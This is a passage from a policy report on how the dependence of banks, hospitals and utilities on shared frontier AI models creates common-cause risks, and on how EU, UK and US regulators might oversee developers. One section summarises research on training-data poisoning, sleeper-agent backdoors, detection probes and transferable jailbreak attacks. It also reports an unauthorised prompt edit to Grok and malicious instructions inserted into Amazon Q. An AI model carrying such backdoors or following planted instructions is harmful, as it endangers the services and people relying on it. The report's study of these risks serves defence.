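If bringing a new supplier into service took six weeks, the bank would need about 95 analysts instead of 20 to last that long, almost as many as it would need with no AI at all. A survey would correctly record an advisory model, human decisions and a manual fallback, even though the bank would fail on the third day.

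Nobody is well placed to collect these numbers. A developer can count a customer's requests but often can't tell which service they support. A bank knows which service its software supports but may not know which model the software supplier uses. A financial regulator can ask banks about both the service and the model, but it won't learn that a hospital and a water company use the same model.

Real disruptions could fill some of the gaps. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, which tested how well customers cope without them. Regulators could still ask operators of essential services what stopped, what slowed down and what they used instead. The test was incomplete, because other companies' models stayed available, and customers that switched to one didn't learn how long their staff could manage without any.

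Incident reports will be more useful if they come from AI developers as well as the organisations that use AI. The FCA plans to extend its existing rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. The UK government is considering a wider reporting duty, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that it might fall only on operators of essential services and not on AI companies. Operators know how a failure affected their patients or customers, but unless developers report too, officials may struggle to tell when small failures in different sectors have the same cause.

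## How can one developer's failure spread to many services?

When services in different sectors run on the same AI model, small failures across them can have the same cause. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event that disables several supposedly separate systems at once. A failure at the developer can spread to these services in three ways: its service goes down, its model gives everyone the same wrong answer, or someone tampers with the model. Outages are the best publicly documented of the three because customers notice them within minutes.

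### What the outage figures measure

Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, studied US complaints to Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. The data run from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 and include 3.72 million reports about four AI services and two cloud companies, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). The four AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot) had a combined six major disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

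A service has a major disruption day when it draws more than ten times its median number of daily reports for the whole period. Ookla counts each service separately, so two services that fail on the same day add two days to the total. The 51 major disruption days are therefore out of a possible 360 (four services over 90 days).

The rise is hard to interpret because each service is compared with its own median. Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025, which lowers its median. If growth in users later pushed its daily reports above ten times that median, an ordinary day would count as a disruption. ChatGPT had four of the five largest AI disruptions in the data, including one day in December 2025 with roughly 68,000 reports, but its median is so high that few days qualify. Growth probably doesn't explain all of Claude's 39 days, since its reports nearly tripled between February and March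 2026. The other three services had 12 major disruption days in early 2026, up from at most six a year earlier.

The reports also can't show how many requests failed, how long the failures lasted, or which organisations lost something important. NoCode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* notes that the reports don't measure uptime. They probably miss many failures at businesses too, because a clerk whose claims software stops working may not know that it runs on Claude.

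Uptime figures look much better. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT was down for roughly eight hours and Claude for roughly 13 over 90 days in mid-2026. That is about 99.6% and 99.4% uptime. These figures also have a weakness, because each company decides which incidents to record and how severe to rate them. On 3 September 2026, for example, US complaints about ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000, but Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's incident record, lists the severity as "minor".

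### When several providers fail together

Three of the largest AI services had trouble at the same time that morning. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's record, lists 13:26 UTC as the start of Claude's main incident. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (still called xAI in many sources), failed at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. OpenAI opened an incident at 14:58. Claude recovered at 16:16, so on the companies' own times all three services were impaired together for 78 minutes.

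It is less clear that they failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic leases computing power from SpaceXAI, but when Engadget published *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), Anthropic had not said whether the failure had affected Claude. ITPro reported that some users suggested people locked out of Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, OpenAI blamed "a routing error", an explanation that does not support the overload theory.

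Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) shows that Duke University's IT department dealt with disruption to both OpenAI and Claude that day. Whatever the cause, someone there who switched from one to the other at the wrong moment would have found both failing.

An outage on 23 July 2026 is better evidence of a shared cause. ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding tool Codex had errors for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the errors to an infrastructure provider, whose maintenance system had removed network routes from more equipment than it should have. After the services first recovered, the provider's automatic defences against traffic-flooding attacks switched on in more regions and blocked traffic, which caused a second round of errors.

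OpenAI did not name the provider, but the details match a failure in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Barua (2026), in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*, gives the same start time and kind of fault, and a repair time that matches to the minute. Barua, whose company sells outage monitoring, found 19 other services that acknowledged problems because of Azure. They included a database company, a security company and a student-finance product that went completely offline. Sixteen of the 19 still had open incidents after Azure recovered.

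Two redundant network paths give little protection if one faulty instruction can reach both. Before maintenance, Azure's software checks that at least one of the two paths will keep working. In one incident, a bug marked extra devices as part of the maintenance, and the check didn't catch the error.

Faults of this kind, which can make a working model unreachable, seem to be common. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services.

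A small fault can also grow as it spreads. On 29 September 2026, Microsoft deployed an update in its Swedish region that cleared a cache, a store of recently used information, at the busiest time of day. Requests to the system behind the cache rose to about 20 times their normal level. Customers' software retried its failed requests, which added to the load, although many of those retries were sensible for each customer. Automatic health checks then kept restarting servers that couldn't reach their database, although the database was healthy, and each restart left fewer servers to do the work. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), customers who used OpenAI's models through that region had intermittent failures for almost six hours.

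Failures also come in clusters. OpenAI's incident on 25 July was its fourth in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). A service whose staff can do its work by hand for a day may still have a backlog when the next outage starts.

### How much does a backup supplier help?

Suppose a service uses two AI suppliers and switches to whichever is working. As an illustration, let each supplier be down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for 0.01 × 0.01 of the year:

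0.0001 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.9 hours a year

Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's failures have a shared cause, such as a cloud that both use. The joint downtime has two parts, the shared failures and the coincidences among the rest:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081, or about 9.5 hours a year

Shared failures contribute 8.8 of those hours and coincidence only 0.7. All the inputs are invented, but the table shows how quickly the total changes with the shared part.

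| Share of failures with a common cause | Time both suppliers are down in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 hours |
| 1% | 1.7 hours |
| 10% | 9.5 hours |
| 50% | 44 hours |

A backup is still well worth having in the 10% case, because it cuts the time without any model from 88 hours to 9.5. A third supplier would only cut this to about 8.8 hours if the shared failures took down all three. A customer with two suppliers would gain far more from finding out which cloud each one uses than from signing a third contract.

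Nobody seems to have published the real share, but the uptime figures for ChatGPT and Claude allow a rough check. If their failures were independent, both would be down at the same time for about 12 minutes a year. On 3 September alone, both were impaired at the same time for 78 minutes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it uses a striking day and a company may count an incident that affects only some requests as less than full downtime, but it is still a reason not to assume that the failures are independent.

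Better incident reports would help, but current ones vary greatly in detail. OpenAI's account of 23 July gives a cause, a timeline and planned repairs. Anthropic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026), on a 45-minute failure in June, states that the company identified the cause but does not disclose it. An outsider can't tell from such a notice whether another supplier had the same problem.

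The calculation also assumes that the backup has enough spare capacity. Suppose two suppliers of equal size each run at 70% of their capacity. If one fails and all its customers switch, the other faces 140% of what it can handle. The first failure then causes the second, even though the companies share no equipment. This becomes more likely as more customers keep a backup. Reserving part of the backup's capacity would solve this for the customers who pay for it.

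### Wrong answers without an outage

Switching to a backup works only if something triggers the switch. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025 while the service kept running. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, according to InfoQ (2025). Another bug corrupted the text of some answers, and the third affected a smaller model for almost two weeks.

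This is the silent degradation that Shelby warned about, and it took weeks to sort out. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints didn't point to any one cause. A customer could have caught the problem by regularly sending the model questions with known answers, but would have needed a fair number of them because the fault affected only a minority of requests.

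Bugs like these are limited to one company, so a different supplier would have been a good backup for a customer who noticed. Some errors, though, affect more than one supplier.

### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether language models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using results from more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them in different ways.

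Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the team used a measure that adjusts for accuracy. By that measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

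These results show why a common safeguard, in which a second model checks the first and a person reviews any disagreement, may be much less effective than it looks. Suppose an office uses two models to sort 10,000 benefit claims into four categories, and each model gets 500 wrong. If the errors are unrelated, both models will be wrong on about 25 claims and will choose the same wrong category on about eight. If hard claims instead cause both models to fail together, so that both are wrong on 200 and agree on 60% of those, about 120 wrong decisions will pass the check. All the figures except the 60% are invented for illustration.

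Most of the models in these experiments are now old, and picking an answer from a list is unlike most office work. Some of the agreement may come from faulty test questions. If the official answer is wrong, good models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and the best models will give it most consistently. That could explain part of the finding about accurate models, but probably not all of it, because the companies train on much of the same public text with similar methods, which is a good reason to expect shared mistakes.

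Attackers can also exploit weaknesses that different developers' models share. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes strings of text that made freely downloadable models comply with harmful requests. When tried on commercial models the researchers had no inside access to, the attacks worked up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's models, 66% on Google's and only 2.1% on Anthropic's. Developers have had three years to improve their defences, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. At the time, a customer who moved from OpenAI to Google would have gained little protection, while one who moved to Anthropic would have escaped nearly all of these attacks. Whether a second supplier helps depends on the particular weakness, and a customer can only find out by testing both models on its own work.

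### Tampering with a model before anyone uses it

An attacker could affect many services at once by altering the model they share. One way is to poison its training data with documents that teach it a hidden behaviour. Developers collect much of their data from public websites, where anyone can publish.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In each model's training data, they planted documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever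 it saw a certain phrase.

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. About 250 were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of its data, roughly 0.00016%.

The result is strong, but the attack tested was fairly weak, because gibberish is easy to notice and harms nobody directly. Approving a fraudulent payment, or giving bad advice only to a certain kind of user, would be more complicated for a model to learn, and the study didn't establish that 250 documents would be enough to teach it during initial training. Frontier models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, and developers filter their data and train models further before release. The attacker also has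 to get the documents into the training set.

Later work suggests that filtering may be harder than it sounds. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues gave models a small amount of extra training on facts that each looked harmless. Training on 90 biographical details, none of which identified Adolf Hitler by itself, led a model to take on Hitler's persona. In another experiment, a model trained only on benevolent goals adopted malevolent ones when told that the year was 1984, because it had inferred which film character it was meant to be. No single training example showed the bad behaviour, so a filter that checks examples one at a time would have had nothing to remove. However, the researchers controlled the extra training completely, which put them in a much stronger position than someone who posts documents on the web.

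A hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but developers may still be able to detect it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models against examples of their bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to see. Other Anthropic researchers found, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), that a simple detector could identify when these models were about to misbehave by reading their internal activity. They cautioned that it might not work as well on hidden behaviour that nobody had planted on purpose.

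Microsoft researchers went further in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Their scanner looks for planted triggers that aren't known in advance, partly by getting the model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner needs the model's files, so a bank that uses a model through an API couldn't run it and would have to trust the developer to do so.

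### Changes by insiders

An insider can change the model or its instructions directly, without tampering with the training data. In May 2025, for example, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the instructions that Grok receives before each conversation on the social network X.

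The unauthorised change reached everyone who used that version of Grok at once, and people noticed quickly because the replies were so odd. A change that made a model slightly more favourable to one supplier's products, or slightly worse at spotting one kind of fraud, could last much longer, so we probably can't judge from this case how soon anyone would catch a careful edit.

The Grok edit changed the model's instructions and left its weights untouched. A company that guards its weights at RAND's highest level is well protected against spies, but it is still vulnerable to this kind of edit if one engineer can rewrite the instructions.

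### What integrity controls are for

Thapa and colleagues list the main controls against tampering. Provenance records show where the data, the model and its other components came from, so a company can trace a bad one. Digital signatures show that nobody has altered a file since its maker approved it. Approval rules stop one person from making an important change alone. Staged updates go to a few users first, and a rollback returns everyone to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

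Thapa and colleagues stress that records and signatures do not show that a model behaves safely. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it, the signature will still be valid, because it proves only that customers received the model the developer meant to send, including any hidden behaviour. Records and signatures therefore need to be combined with tests of what the model does and limits on what it is allowed to do.

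Rollback is similarly limited. It works well against a bad change made yesterday, but if the training data was poisoned two years ago, every version since may be affected, and the last clean one may be too old to use. The customer then needs a different model or a way to work without one.

Customers also struggle to check this themselves. Inventories of the parts of an AI system are still immature, according to Thapa and colleagues, and operators of critical infrastructure often rely on models that the supplier controls. A power company that doesn't know which model its software supplier uses can't easily check where that model's training data came from.

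### Why the harm grows with the number of users

Tampering with a model takes an attacker about the same effort whether ten services use it or ten thousand, but the possible gain rises with every service that adopts it. Each customer that chooses a popular model therefore makes it a better target and raises the risk for the others. Customers have no reason to consider that risk to others when choosing a supplier.

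The harm may also grow faster than the number of services that fail, because services act as each other's fallback. A hospital that loses its triage system can send ambulances to the next town, unless the hospital there uses the same model. A bank can hire temporary staff to clear a backlog, unless every other bank needs them that week. Organisations can each handle their own failure when ten are spread over a year, but the region may not be able to cope if all ten happen on the same morning.

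A widely used model has the advantage of more people watching it. Users helped expose both the Grok change and Claude's bugs. A developer with many customers can also afford better security than a small one. If everyone moved to separate, less well-protected models, there might be fewer large failures but more failures in total. Large failures matter more for an essential service, but it isn't obvious that avoiding them is always worth having more failures overall.

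### Which links have people observed?

Thapa and colleagues offer a five-part account of how frontier AI changes the risks to critical infrastructure, and it helps to connect outages, shared errors and tampering:

1. New capabilities make attacks cheaper and faster.
2. Attackers get in through data, models and suppliers.
3. Failures spread between systems that share a model, a data source or a supplier.
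4. People lose effective control, because they trust the model too much or can't act in time.
5. Organisations lack the staff, tools or plans to respond.

Tampering can pass through all five parts. A shared error needs no attacker, so it mostly starts at the third part, with several services using similar models, and becomes harmful at the fourth, when staff accept the answer. An outage also starts at the third part but usually skips the fourth, because staff have no answer to accept. Its harm depends on the fifth part, especially on whether staff have a plan for working without the model.

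The account also suggests measuring the time from the start of a failure to its containment. On 23 July, OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic after about an hour, and everything worked again in less than seven hours. Claude's bugs in 2025 lasted for weeks. No one can give a figure for a well-hidden backdoor, because it can't be contained until someone finds it. Outages are very easy to detect, so plans and drills designed for them may do little against bugs like Claude's or hidden backdoors.

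| Link | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud fault takes down an AI developer's service | OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026 | Observed |
| A developer's fault reaches other companies' products | The code editor Cursor blamed an "upstream Anthropic issue" for three hours of errors in August 2026, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 5* (2026) | Observed |
| One cause takes down several developers | The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026 | Overlap observed, common cause unconfirmed |
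| Different companies' models make the same mistake | Tests on more than 350 models | Observed in tests, inferred for working services |
| A few hundred documents plant a hidden behaviour | Models of up to 13 billion parameters | Observed in experiments, inferred for frontier models |
| One unauthorised change reaches all of a service's users | Grok in May 2025 | Observed for instructions, inferred for weights |
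| A model's failure spreads from one essential service to another | The power-grid scenario of Thapa and colleagues | Inferred |

The last link, which would turn a model's failure into a national emergency, has the least evidence behind it. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources and found 157 relevant to new capabilities but only 23 relevant to the spread of failures between systems. They describe that evidence as sparse and warn that their counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often these events happen. Their grid scenario is plausible, but nobody has yet reported it happening in a real control room.

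In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. The failure involved no attacker, and it reached so many essential services because they had all installed the same program with deep access to their computers. Most hospitals and power companies don't yet rely on frontier models in this way, and use them mainly to draft, summarise and search. As organisations let AI agents change records and run equipment, the comparison with CrowdStrike will become closer.

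## What would covering dependence require of a developer?

A developer that agreed to guard against other people's dependence on its models would first have to say what that means in practice. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* drew on more than 50 experts, who couldn't agree on a definition of AI resilience. A backup team uses the term for restoring a system after an agent has deleted something, while an infrastructure team uses it for being able to switch models when one has an outage or costs too much. A promise to "support resilience" is too vague to audit, but an auditor could check seven narrower duties.

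| Duty | What it prevents | Main cost | How an auditor checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of critical customers and shared suppliers | The developer changes a model without knowing that an emergency service runs on it | Staff time, and a list that attackers would love to have | Finds hospitals and banks known to use the model, and looks for them on the map |
| Impact tolerances | The developer restores its most profitable customers first | Spare computing power | Compares the longest outages in the logs with the agreed limits |
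| Tested fallbacks | A plan turns out to be unworkable on the day | Idle equipment and disruptive drills | Watches an unannounced drill and times it |
| Notice before a model changes or retires | An update makes a service worse, or a model disappears while customers still need it | Chips that go on running old models | Compares the release log with the notices customers received |
| Portability to another supplier | Customers can't leave a failing supplier | Lost customers, and tests of a second model | Times a trial move that uses only what the developer exports |
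| Incident reports to dependent operators | Operators lose hours working out what is wrong | Staff, false alarms and possible lawsuits | Compares when engineers found the fault with when operators heard of it |
| Plan for insolvency | The servers stop when the money runs out | Money held in reserve | Checks the reserve and has someone else start the service |

### Where the duties get difficult

Mapping the essential services that rely on its model is the hardest duty for a developer to start and the most useful, because the other duties depend on it. A developer can list its direct customers from its invoices. If a hospital uses the model through another company's product, the developer would have to require that company, by contract, to name the essential services that use the product. Someone at the hospital would also have to supply that information. *Securing Critical Infrastructure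 in the Age of AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a participant who described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior executives toss to each other.

The map must also show what the developer itself relies on, including its network cables. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* points out that traffic from widely scattered data centres passes through a few exchange points, and that fibre, power lines and roads often share a corridor. A digger that cuts through cables in one place may therefore disconnect two data centres in different towns.

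For impact tolerances, the longest outage matters more than average uptime. A service that works 99.9% of the year can still fail once for almost nine hours. A developer can promise to restore service within a set time, but a customer such as a hospital has to judge whether it can go without the model for that long.

A developer's fallback is usually spare servers, and their location matters. Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, so a developer has to plan for losing a whole region. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, while a large transformer can take months or years to replace. An auditor should watch the switch to another region happen because, according to ITPro, a policy document proves only that a business intends to govern its AI, not that it can.

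Customers need notice of more than new weights, because changes to a model's standing instructions or safety filters can also alter its answers. But a developer may make several such changes a week, and customers would soon ignore that many warnings. It would be better to let them choose a fixed version and warn them only before that version changes or ends. An auditor can check whether the fixed version stays the same by giving it the same test questions every month. The developer would still need an exception for urgent security fixes, which it would explain as soon as possible afterwards.

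Portability requires the customer to have its instructions to the model, its test cases, its records and any data it supplied for extra training, but not the developer's weights. A second model will still answer differently, so the customer has to test it before relying on it. Switching also reduces dependence much less if both suppliers use the same cloud.

Incident reports should include near misses. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. No service went down, so a rule that covered only outages would not have required Amazon to inform users.

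The insolvency plan needs money and someone to run the model. Suppose it costs $5 million a month to serve only the essential customers, and they need four months to move. The developer then needs a $20 million reserve that its other creditors can't claim. It could also leave a copy of the weights with a custodian who would take over the service. But that copy could be stolen, and a developer at RAND's highest security level would probably not want it in another company's building. Paying the existing staff to run the existing servers for four months avoids the extra copy, but a court or administrator would have to allow it.

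### How the EU supervises banks' technology suppliers

Financial regulators already impose versions of most of these duties, though mainly on banks and their cloud suppliers.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. They must keep a register of their contracts for computer services and test their continuity plans at least once a year. For services that support critical functions, they need an exit strategy and contracts that oblige the supplier to warn them of developments that could seriously affect the service, and to keep serving them while they move to another supplier. Contracts must also secure the company's access to its data if the supplier becomes insolvent, but that access would not keep an AI model running.

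DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They start from banks' registers of the suppliers they use, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Combining these registers solves part of the mapping problem. A supplier has six weeks to object before the decision becomes final, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

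Designated suppliers face annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the supervisory authorities' own team at about 30 people. The first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, which works out to fewer than two supervisors per company, although staff from national authorities join the inspections. Banks remain responsible for their own risks.

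The oversight has a weakness that would matter for AI, which is that the lead overseer can fine a supplier for withholding information or blocking an inspection but can only recommend changes to the service itself. If the supplier refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. For a bank that can't manage without the supplier, stopping would cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report a further doubt, that regulators' control over the cloud companies could be limited even though the list includes some suppliers' EU subsidiaries.

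The list may also miss important companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) argues that some unlisted suppliers could meet the criteria, and notes that a global outage struck the day the list came out. The law firm suggests that supervisors might reach companies further down the chain by examining listed suppliers' subcontracting. This could matter for a developer whose model a bank buys through a cloud company.

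The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*), which is good reason to watch suppliers closely. DORA produces the kind of record that is missing for AI in hospitals.

### The UK puts more duties on the supplier

The UK's regime for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury designated the first companies for oversight 18 months later, in July 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. The designations cover parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA began jointly overseeing the designated businesses on 13 July, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced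 by Treasury* (2026).

The British rules are closer to the seven duties than DORA is, because many bind the supplier itself. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares the six fundamental rules to the broad principles that banks follow. More detailed requirements apply to each service that financial stability depends on. The supplier must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind the service, and set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for it. It must test whether it can stay within that level, report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers, and prepare for an orderly end to the service.

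Microsoft has promised to comply. Google Cloud said the regime could improve the long-term resilience of British finance if regulators implement it well, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Such public statements are easy to make, but they suggest that large suppliers consider these duties bearable.

Under the regime, the Treasury may designate a supplier only to manage systemic risks to the UK financial sector, as Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) explains. If every hospital in the country depended on one model and no bank used it, the Treasury could not designate its developer. DORA is also limited to finance.

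### Has anyone designated a frontier developer?

Neither regime is known to have designated a company whose main business is AI models. Regulators have designated Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop frontier models and have frontier safety frameworks, but they designated them as cloud suppliers. Regulators could extend their oversight to a model sold through one of those clouds if they decided that the financial system relied on it.

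This will probably change soon, at least in the EU. In December 2026, DORA's joint oversight director, Marc Andries, said that AI companies would probably meet the criteria in future, though he gave no date. An official at Ireland's central bank said it was only a matter of time, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Andries also said that AI companies were interested in joining, and DORA lets suppliers apply for designation without waiting for regulators to choose them.

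Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, which wanted faster action, told the Treasury in January 2026 to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The July list met that request for cloud providers but not for AI providers. The Treasury expects to designate more suppliers over time.

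### The United States relies on volunteers

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, the US Department of Homeland Security coordinates voluntary partnerships across 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. AI is not one of the 16 sectors.

In November 2024, DHS published a framework that divided responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. DHS asked developers mainly to design models securely, test them for failures and dangerous abilities, and tell customers about their limits. It asked operators to oversee the AI they used and prepare for incidents. The division is sensible, but it leaves a gap between the developers' duties and the operators',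 because a hospital can't prepare to lose a model without knowing how much warning it will get.

The framework was voluntary, and the administration that wrote it left office two months later. A column in SC Media, by an executive at the data-recovery company Rubrik, still recommended it in 2026. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, also found gaps in DHS's guidance to federal agencies on judging AI risks in their sectors, both in how to identify potential risks and in how to evaluate their level. GAO said DHS agreed to fix the gaps.

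Several groups now want the United States to do more. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes uninterrupted computing as a national security priority, because a failure in a data centre could set off failures in other critical systems. In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It makes 18 recommendations and argues that operational resilience should be a central aim of AI security policy. It focuses mainly on attackers who use AI against industrial equipment. A power company that followed its advice would recover faster from any failure, but wouldn't necessarily have a plan for losing its own AI.

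The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the study by Pendleton and colleagues in December. The study mainly argues that governments and companies should apply established resilience practices now, before changing course becomes too expensive. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the security consequences ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think operators are repeating the pattern with AI, with more at stake. The failure of an AI control system at a utility may cut off power or water, whereas a faulty model at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert. They also think the current boom in AI investment can bear the cost of the resilience practices.

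The argument about timing is convincing for some duties. A hospital can rehearse a manual fallback cheaply while its staff still remember the work, and a developer can add a question about essential services to its contracts before it has thousands of them. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in. Not every duty is clearly urgent, however. Few essential services yet appear to depend on a frontier model, and a costly rule written today might suit the technology badly in three years.

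### Should the United States designate AI as a critical sector?

Americans for Responsible Innovation made the most specific American proposal in August 2026. It asks the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which would cover models, data centres, chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It applies a four-part test that CISA proposed for new sectors:

1. The sector's parts provide a common function.
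2. Disruption would do debilitating harm.
3. Existing rules don't manage the risks adequately.
4. Coordination through a designation would help.

Designation would give AI a lead federal agency, which could work with companies on security and resilience standards. The government could identify the most important companies and give them priority for help. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could. Companies would also come under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Separately, Congress would fund research and direct CISA to set up a task force on data-centre security, which would work with companies on enforceable standards.

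Only some of this is relevant to dependence. Identifying the most important companies would help with the map, and resilience standards could include tested fallbacks. But the 2022 act is about cyber incidents, so an outage from a faulty update probably wouldn't count. The proposal contains nothing specific on notice before a developer retires a model, portability or insolvency. It is mainly about foreign attackers, but most outages that customers experience don't involve an attacker.

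Critics of designating AI a critical infrastructure sector point out that CISA proposed considering space systems and the bioeconomy as new sectors, but the president designated neither in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators and the bioeconomy's risks resembled those elsewhere, whereas AI has no adequate regulator and faces unusual threats such as stolen weights. The reply doesn't address the reason officials gave for rejecting a space sector, which was that space was already part of so many other sectors. That is at least as true of AI.

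Another problem is deciding which agency would be in charge. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicts in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that agencies will fight over the role, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have led much of the recent work on AI. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, prefers CISA because it already manages eight sectors and is used to working across government. CISA may not have the staff, though. It had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting another quarter, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The agency has since said it plans to hire more than 300 people.

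The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, considers critical infrastructure policy "simply unfit" for regulating AI because its boundaries are so unclear that almost anything can qualify. CISA seems to share part of this concern. Its acting director said the agency was shifting its focus from broad sectors to the specific systems whose loss would do the most harm, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*.

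Adding individual companies to existing sectors may be simpler than creating a new one. Hayden told CyberScoop that a DHS programme called ANCHOR-CI, which began in July 2026, allows CISA's director to do this. The director could add OpenAI or Anthropic to the information technology sector without a fight over which agency is responsible for AI. Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, expects the government to designate such companies eventually. But he warns that the existing 16 sectors work in very different ways, so requiring an AI sector to "function like the other 16" would settle little.

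Companies might fear that designation would bring heavy regulation. The SC Media column proposes designating AI now, but without rigid checklists. The author's employer sells recovery products and would benefit from more spending on them, but the concern is reasonable. American designation consists largely of free services, coordination and shared intelligence. This makes it easier to accept than DORA, but it also means that designation alone would give a hospital few new rights against its supplier.

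### What developers promise now

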